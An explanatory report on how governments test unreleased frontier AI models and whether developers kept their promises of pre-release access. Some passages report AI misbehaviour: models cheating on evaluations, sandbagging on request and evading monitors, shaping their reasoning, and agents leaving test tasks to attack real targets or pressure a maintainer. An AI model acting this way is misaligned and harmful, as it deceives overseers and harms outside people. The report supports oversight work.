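| Meta | None known | Yes |
| NVIDIA | None known | Yes |
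| Amazon | None known | No |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None known | No |

Meta and NVIDIA can therefore cite a White House commitment on safety without having publicly agreed to let the government test anything. Microsoft has no such commitment but has agreed to testing by CAISI, which is more useful to a government that wants to examine a model.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow their work. The Accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

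### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

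At first nothing public gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that, after the Force's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton said the Force had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure companies carried out their commitments. The Force also asked a council of presidential science advisers to study three sets of risks: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

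A timetable followed on 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

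The dates are in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards that the auditor could check its controls against. The wording is softest on the board committee, even though that committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes what the auditor finds. Still, the dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, since by early January outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

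A company could meet all these deadlines without giving government officials access to a model. Clayton's priority seems to be notification. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he describes a process for companies to report incidents promptly, which the Force may recommend making compulsory. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Officials would have learned about those applications sooner under a reporting duty, but it would not have let them test the agents beforehand.

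## What does a government test of an unreleased model involve?

Under the voluntary agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, a company gives officials access to a nearly finished model, the officials test it, and the company decides what to do about the results. Much of this stays private, but system cards, UK AISI's posts and surveys of the companies show a good deal of how it works.

### Delivery

Testers normally use an API to send requests to a copy of the model on the developer's servers. That copy is a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during its development.

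A developer may provide several checkpoints. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of GPT-5.5 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. CAISI and UK AISI both used this access to test the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards. An early checkpoint gives testers time to set up their equipment and spot a large jump in ability. The launch candidate is closer to what customers will get, but it arrives with little time left to fix problems.

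### What each form of access reveals

Testers who use the ordinary interface, with every safeguard on, see what a member of the public could get out of the model. They may badly underestimate what it can do, because they could mistake refusal for inability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a set of tasks that involve writing code to prove that a security flaw can be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of them with its normal safeguards and 92% with the looser settings that OpenAI offers to vetted security specialists.

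Developers can also switch off the filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The model's training to refuse such requests stays in place, so testers can find out how much protection comes from the filters and how much from the model.

A "helpful-only" version goes further, because the developer has left out the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It is the best of these forms for measuring dangerous abilities, since it approximates what someone would have after getting past all the safeguards. Testers also need a safeguarded version to measure how hard the safeguards are to get past. SecureBio had both for Astra and found that a safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared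 with 99%.

Some testers can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can help them tell whether the model gave a wrong answer because it couldn't do the task, chose not to, or suspected a test. This evidence is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to control how its reasoning looked, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it.

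Internal documents help most with testing safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and its monitoring models' chains of thought. Testers who know what a filter should catch can concentrate on its likely weak points. But because they know more than most attackers would, a gap they find in two days might take an outsider much longer to find.

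The deepest forms of access let testers fine-tune the model or give them direct access to its weights or internal activity. The Future of Life Institute's surveys listed both as possible answers, and no developer reported giving either to an outside tester. This gap is serious for open-weight releases, which Meta sometimes considers. The highest level of access Meta reported was helpful-only.

### How long testers get, and on what terms

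The table combines the Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator sheet with its summer 2026 survey. Each duration is the longest continuous access that any outside tester had, so a government institute may have had less. A dash marks a point that the published answers don't make clear.

| Developer and model | Highest level of access | Longest window | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Helpful-only | 2 to 3 weeks | – |
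| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Helpful-only, with visible reasoning for testers who need it | 2 to 3 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Filters off | – | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Helpful-only | More than 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
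| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | Helpful-only | – | None |
| Meta (2026) | Helpful-only | – | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | API access, level not given | – | – |

These are the companies' own answers, and the institute could not check them independently. xAI reported the longest window but did not name its testers, which makes its answer particularly hard to verify.

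Developers also differ on whether they keep a record of the tests. Google DeepMind said it does not log what testers send or what the model answers. Anthropic's 2025 tests used settings that prevent storage, and OpenAI offers such settings on request where technically feasible. Storage matters particularly to government testers because their questions might reveal what officials know about a weapon. A developer that kept the questions could also train its next model on them, which would make the test useless.

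OpenAI reported in both rounds that outside tests finished after the model was already widely used inside the company, which is late for detecting dangers that arise from internal use.

### From test results to a release decision

Government testers ask the model questions on subjects such as virology and give it tasks with the tools to carry them out, often inside a simulated computer network. They also attack its safeguards and look for signs that it pursues aims of its own. When UK AISI looked for such signs in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it varied key features of the test environment to see which ones affected the model's behaviour.

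Testers need to read the records of what a model did, which can be very long, because a score alone can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists won't notice a huge mistake the agent made along the way. The model may also have cheated. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

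The developer usually sees the results before anyone else. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a confidentiality agreement covers pre-release findings, so testers need its approval to publish them. It lets testers correct factual errors in its summaries of their work, but it has the final say on what goes into the system card. Google DeepMind publishes its own high-level summary. OpenAI also said that CAISI and UK AISI sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

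For Astra, the Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation partly on an internal report on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. Outside testers are most likely to make a difference by finding a specific weakness early enough for engineers to fix it. OpenAI asked the four private firms that tried to break Astra's safeguards to submit records of their attacks so that engineers could fix the weaknesses they found. A finding that a model is too capable is harder to act on, because the remedy may be a delay or a narrower release.

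### UK AISI and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* later that month. The evaluation covers only hacking. The testers explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access to the target networks. They did not disclose when they received the model, how long they had it, or which safeguards Anthropic had switched off.

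UK AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level exercises 73% of the time, while no model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The 73% is an average over five runs, each of up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

These exercises test skills separately, but a real attack combines many of them. UK AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

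Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model would succeed. With three successes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. More attempts would narrow the interval, but each could use 100 million tokens, so ten could use a billion for one model on one simulation. At this scale, a cap on testers' use of a model matters a great deal because it can limit how many attempts they run.

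Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, this one of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so UK AISI could not tell how good the model was at attacking industrial equipment.

UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. It did not claim more, because its simulations had no human defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The post ends with basic advice for organisations that might be attacked, such as installing security updates and controlling access.

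There is no public sign that the test changed Anthropic's release plans. Anthropic had already restricted the model when it announced it, and had launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. UK AISI's results support that caution. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a laboratory score as a forecast of harm. But GPT-5.5 launched with safeguards, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the ability itself is harmless.

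### UK AISI and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI published a test of whether Astra would, without being asked, attack targets outside its task by tampering with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). UK AISI ran the test entirely in simulation, using a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how often Astra would misbehave for customers, because they use it with the filters on and mostly for other work.

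OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. Its system card describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse when it faces a difficult hacking task with a tempting shortcut. An outside test is most useful when it covers situations that the developer's tests don't.

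The finding also concerned a risk that OpenAI regards as central. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a model with Critical cyber abilities needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. For the launch, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop the model partway through a task, though the company concedes that harm may occur before the monitor intervenes.

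OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and UK AISI published its account on 28 September. OpenAI says the new monitor came from its experience using Astra internally. There is no public evidence that UK AISI's result delayed the launch or changed its terms.

### What a short test can miss

Dangerous abilities may take a long time to appear. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a web browser. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break into the public version. Testers who have two weeks, a usage cap and several subjects to cover can't run many tests this long. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the results are better read as a minimum for what the model can do.

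A model may change after a government tests it. In May 2026, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three in April could be chance, given so few attempts. But the newer checkpoint also completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A government relying on the April result would have had outdated information within about a month.

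Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary model card. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version they tested. Minor changes probably don't matter much, but an outside tester has to take the developer's word that they were minor.

Test results also lose value faster as progress speeds up. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

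The hardest problem is sandbagging, when a model performs badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when told to, and could evade monitors built specifically to catch it. Testers therefore can't rely on those monitors to rule out sandbagging, though the finding doesn't show that Astra would sandbag unprompted. A model might also work out who is testing it. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed-off test environment and took precautions to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

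### CAISI's capacity and silence

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least twenty times CAISI's budget each year on embedded evaluators.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still running the centre on an acting basis. Other staff have left too. These departures make it harder for a small organisation to prepare for a model that it may receive at short notice and have for two weeks.

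CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the open-weight model Kimi K3. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI's reports on AI safety had suddenly stopped. CAISI may still be testing, since much of its work was never public. But without reports, outsiders can't judge whether a test was thorough, and a company can't easily cite a good result as independent evidence.

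Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on those two sources, because the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre is not publishing its results, so readers cannot check them for signs of interference.

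### When the test itself causes harm

To measure a model's full capabilities, testers give it powerful tools and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, agents undergoing such testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left their assignment and targeted real people and organisations on the internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August.

UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

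In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The agents' activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security system detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the agents live or had told them what not to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside it. UK AISI noted that this can't be the full explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

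The institute is now adding live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and testers will have to justify giving a model any internet access. But an agent without the internet can't download tools that a real attacker would use. Some testers already accept this limitation. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported working without public internet access and still found serious flaws in real products.

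This incident seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, since UK AISI has no model to sell and the report was embarrassing for it. Some commentators had suspected that similar incidents were stunts to show off the developers' new tools, according to Out-Law.

Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

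Halting the testing was a reasonable precaution after such incidents, but it temporarily prevented outsiders from checking for the behaviour that had caused concern. Because the testing is voluntary, Anthropic could decide when to stop it and when to let it resume, and could have released a model in the meantime.

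## Have developers given the access they promised?

Developers have given governments early access to many models, but outsiders can seldom check that access against a promise. The frameworks don't promise it. The promises are instead in agreements with testing bodies, in politicians' accounts of what companies told them, and in announcements about single models. For any release, one of four findings applies:

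- Kept: the developer had promised a government access to the model and gave it before release.
- Broken: the developer had promised access but gave it late or not at all.
- No promise: the developer had not promised that government access, whatever it did in practice.
- Cannot be checked: the terms of the promise, or the facts about the test, are not public.

The strongest evidence is a statement by the government tester, which knows what it received and when, though an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to play down a refusal. A developer's system card is the next strongest. The developer chooses what to include, but a tester could object if the card misdescribed its work. Companies' answers to surveys and journalists are weaker because they often lack supporting detail, though an answer that embarrasses the company deserves more trust. Press reports from unnamed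 sources are the weakest, but they still matter because neither a company nor an institute is likely to announce that the company has refused a test.

The British government often withholds the strongest kind of evidence, its own confirmation that it had access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their public release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on which models it can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that UK AISI aims to publish results where possible. The MP had asked about models the companies had already released, so secrecy wasn't needed to protect their launch plans, as it can be before a model is announced.

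### The 2023 promise to Britain

The oldest promise of access dates from 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, he got each of them to agree to give his government their latest models before release. Sunak announced the arrangement at London Tech Week that June. Morrison, reporting the speech for the New Statesman, described the arrangement as early access for British researchers to help them study safety and reduce risks.

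The agreement doesn't appear to have a published text. After the Bletchley summit that November, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The published summit statement commits no company to such testing, so the MPs had only the government's description to rely on.

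In 2024 Politico reported that three of the four developers said to have agreed at Bletchley to give UK AISI access had yet to do so. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed this in its report of 28 May 2024, and Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the committee as "concerned". The MPs wrote that, if the reports were true, the lack of access would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust.

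The committee asked the government to confirm which models UK AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether developers had made changes as a result or declined to. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons. It said a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement". The word "reported" suggests that the MPs responsible for scrutinising the policy had not seen the agreement's terms.

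Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, and got no reply. UK AISI partly answered the question in 2024, when it published its first baseline results and said that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies since Bletchley. This fits Politico's account fairly well, since three of four developers giving no access would leave one that did. It is also consistent with the other three being willing but slow.

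On this evidence, outsiders cannot check the 2024 complaint or tell whether the three developers broke their promises. A developer that promised to share its next model doesn't have to do so until it has one, and the public terms don't establish which models counted or how early UK AISI should have received them.

UK AISI's access seems to have improved after that. Officials said in November 2024 that it had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, 2024). By October 2025 the total was more than 30, according to Narayan's answer to Parliament (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). These totals don't measure how often companies gave early access, because UK AISI also tests models after release. Its baseline exercise in April 2024 used only publicly available ones. Cavanaugh and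 Camilleri provide better evidence of early access. They note that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before deployment, which required regular early access to at least one developer's models.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025. Google called the model "experimental" and claimed that it beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days it had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google published nothing about safety tests at the time.

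On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing model card to TechCrunch. She said Google used experimental releases to collect user feedback and would publish a model card when the product was ready for full launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that journalists had since asked Google whether the American or British government had tested the model, and that Google had not answered.

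Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty British parliamentarians from several parties had signed it when it came out on 29 August 2025, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories, who include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul Commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind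 of ‘breach of trust’*).

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", a spokesperson said, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March, though the spokesperson's statement could easily be read to mean that UK AISI had tested it before then. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

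PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of Commitment I and the letter of Commitment VIII. The first charge is fairly weak, because Google says it assessed the risks before deployment, and companies only have to consider outside results "as appropriate".

The charge under Commitment VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain "how, if at all" governments take part in assessing its models, but it left a direct question about this unanswered for more than four months. In Google's defence, the commitment has no deadline and Google did eventually answer. The commitments also let a company withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. That exception is unlikely to cover the name of a government tester, which OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish. Google kept its promise, but only after the model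 had been in wide use for five months.

The Seoul Commitments don't require companies to give governments early access, so neither charge is about the lack of it. The relevant promise is the one made to Sunak. If Google DeepMind had agreed to share its latest models before release, and the agreement still applied in March 2025, then Google broke it by its own admission. But the agreement may have lapsed when Sunak left office in 2024, although Google's statement in August 2025 still presented testing by UK AISI as part of its normal process. Google might also say that "release" meant the full launch, which came later.

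That second defence would make the promise almost worthless. The Future of Life Institute recorded that the deepest access Google gave outside testers was to a version labelled "Preview 05-06", apparently named for its date, 6 May. By then the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks. Google reported this access when asked about pre-deployment testing, so it seems to count a test as "pre-deployment" if it comes before the release of a later version of a model that people already use.

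The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared an experimental release to a car manufacturer inviting the public to report what happens "when the brakes don't work". The letter also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, and for each report to name the government agencies and other outside testers and give the dates of their tests. Publishing the dates alone would settle most arguments of this kind and reveal little about the model.

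### Other late and missing reports

Like Google, OpenAI has published late. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously. It published no report for GPT-4.1, saying this was "not a frontier model" because its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Nolan.

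OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1 is defensible, since a weaker model is unlikely to add much danger. But OpenAI's agreement with the US institute covers only "major" new models, and a company with such an agreement could use the same reasoning to narrow its promise of access without breaking it.

xAI's record is the thinnest. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report for it by the end of August, TIME reported. Later that year, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its unnamed outside testers had finished before its own staff used the model widely. Its model card for Grok 4.1, dated 17 November 2025, doesn't specify any outside testing. In 2026 xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, according to the Future of Life Institute. A card that doesn't mention governments falls short of Commitment VIII, which xAI could meet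 by stating that none takes part.

A missing card doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. A government institute may have spent weeks with it under a confidentiality agreement.

### Release by release

The table covers only access by governments. "Kept" means a government body tested the model before release, even very briefly, because the length and depth of access that each company owes are not public. The findings on the early promise to Britain depend on Sunak having described it accurately and on the promise still applying. The table omits several releases from the second half of 2026, including xAI's Grok 4.6, so it can't be used to calculate how often developers give access.

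| Model | Released | Government tester | Tested before release? | Who says so | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | UK AISI | No | Google | Broken |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | None named | – | – | No published promise |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None named | – | xAI | No published promise |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Yes | OpenAI | Kept |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Yes | Anthropic | Kept for Britain; cannot be checked for the US |
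| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | None named | – | xAI | No published promise |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Yes | An MP's question; the minister did not confirm it | Kept, if the MP was right |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | None named | – | Google | Cannot be checked |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (limited) | UK AISI | Not stated | UK AISI | Cannot be checked |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | None named | – | Meta | No published promise |
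| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | Anthropic | Kept for Britain; cannot be checked for the US |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI | Yes | OpenAI | Kept |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | UK AISI | Cannot be checked |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK AISI; also a US government review | Yes | UK AISI; OpenAI | Kept |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Autumn 2026 (limited) | UK AISI had no access | No | UK AISI | Not kept for Britain |
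| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | UK AISI for the test, OpenAI for its timing | Kept |

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a kept promise, with better evidence than any other row in the table. OpenAI made a public, specific promise that August to ask government agencies to test the model before deployment, and UK AISI itself has confirmed that it had early access.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the evidence comes from both the tester and the developer. UK AISI published results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's public release, and OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-launch version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The access was fairly deep, because the testers worked with the model's safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026)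 reports that both Astra models took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. UK AISI had expected the exercise to challenge models for much longer. Its findings reached the prime minister before they were published.

Anthropic's record with the American government is harder to assess. Its August 2024 agreement gives the US institute access to major new models before release, but the evidence collected by the Future of Life Institute names only UK AISI as a government tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI may have tested both and preferred to keep its work private, as OpenAI says it sometimes does. Anthropic's survey answer on Opus 4.7 also left out some of UK AISI's work. It mentioned only cyber tests, whereas the system card also describes UK AISI examining an unreleased version for signs of misaligned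 behaviour, with full access to its chain of thought. The absence of CAISI from that answer is therefore weak evidence that it didn't test the model.

The British entry for Mythos 5.1 is a special case because Anthropic apparently withheld the model at the White House's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that a new OpenAI model would also bypass UK AISI. Washington has since reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

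Google's record after Gemini 2.5 Pro is mixed. The MP who questioned Narayan assumed that UK AISI had tested Gemini 3 before release. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google named the same three private testers as before and no government body, but it introduced them with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete. Google DeepMind signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026, after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so it had made no known promise to the American government when it released the model.

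Meta has not published a promise to give governments access, but it did involve outsiders early. It named eight private organisations that worked on Muse Spark, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests finished before its staff began using the model widely. By this measure Meta did better than OpenAI, whose outside tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 finished only after wide internal use had begun.

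A developer's work with government can also stop between one release and the next. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported in 2025 that it had worked on safety evaluations with an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It said it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5, its next model in the index.

### What a study of conduct found

Evidence from individual cases depends heavily on which disputes journalists pursued. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. It examines the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but not xAI.

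The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each scored 0 or 1. The commitment on sharing information, for example, became four indicators: whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with governments, whether it belongs to a forum for sharing, and whether that forum covers risks. To earn a point, a company must itself have published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

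The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, the gap is weak evidence of whether signing changed any company's behaviour.

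Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored a point for sharing information with governments. Both earned it through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which allow the institute to access their models directly and assess the risks. Wang and colleagues counted a signed agreement as proof of sharing, whether or not the institute had tested a model. The result therefore shows that both companies had arranged access by the end of 2024, but not how much access they gave.

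A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise either. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. Google scored zero on sharing with governments, but it could have shared a lot privately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that companies making public promises to a government should show how they keep them.

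Other features of the method raise scores. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce them. The researchers also gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company did something else that undermined it. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US institute, though the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it.

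The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one is probably right. Of the sixteen companies, eleven scored zero on all three indicators and three scored two out of three. The other two scored somewhere in between, so they must have scored one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

MIT Technology Review had made a simpler check in 2024, asking the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since signing. Six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found progress on red-teaming but less evidence of progress on sharing information. The two checks reached similar conclusions from different evidence, so the low scores on sharing are less likely to result only from the researchers' strict rules.

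Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the commitments, which they say the White House wrote vaguely and set up no way to monitor. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, listing what they did and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken. A report on government access could simply list the model, the agency, and the dates access began and ended.

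### When a developer changes the promise first

Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on their pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes prominent critics of the industry. This is a reason for caution about their verdict, but anyone can confirm the changes by comparing the old and new frameworks.

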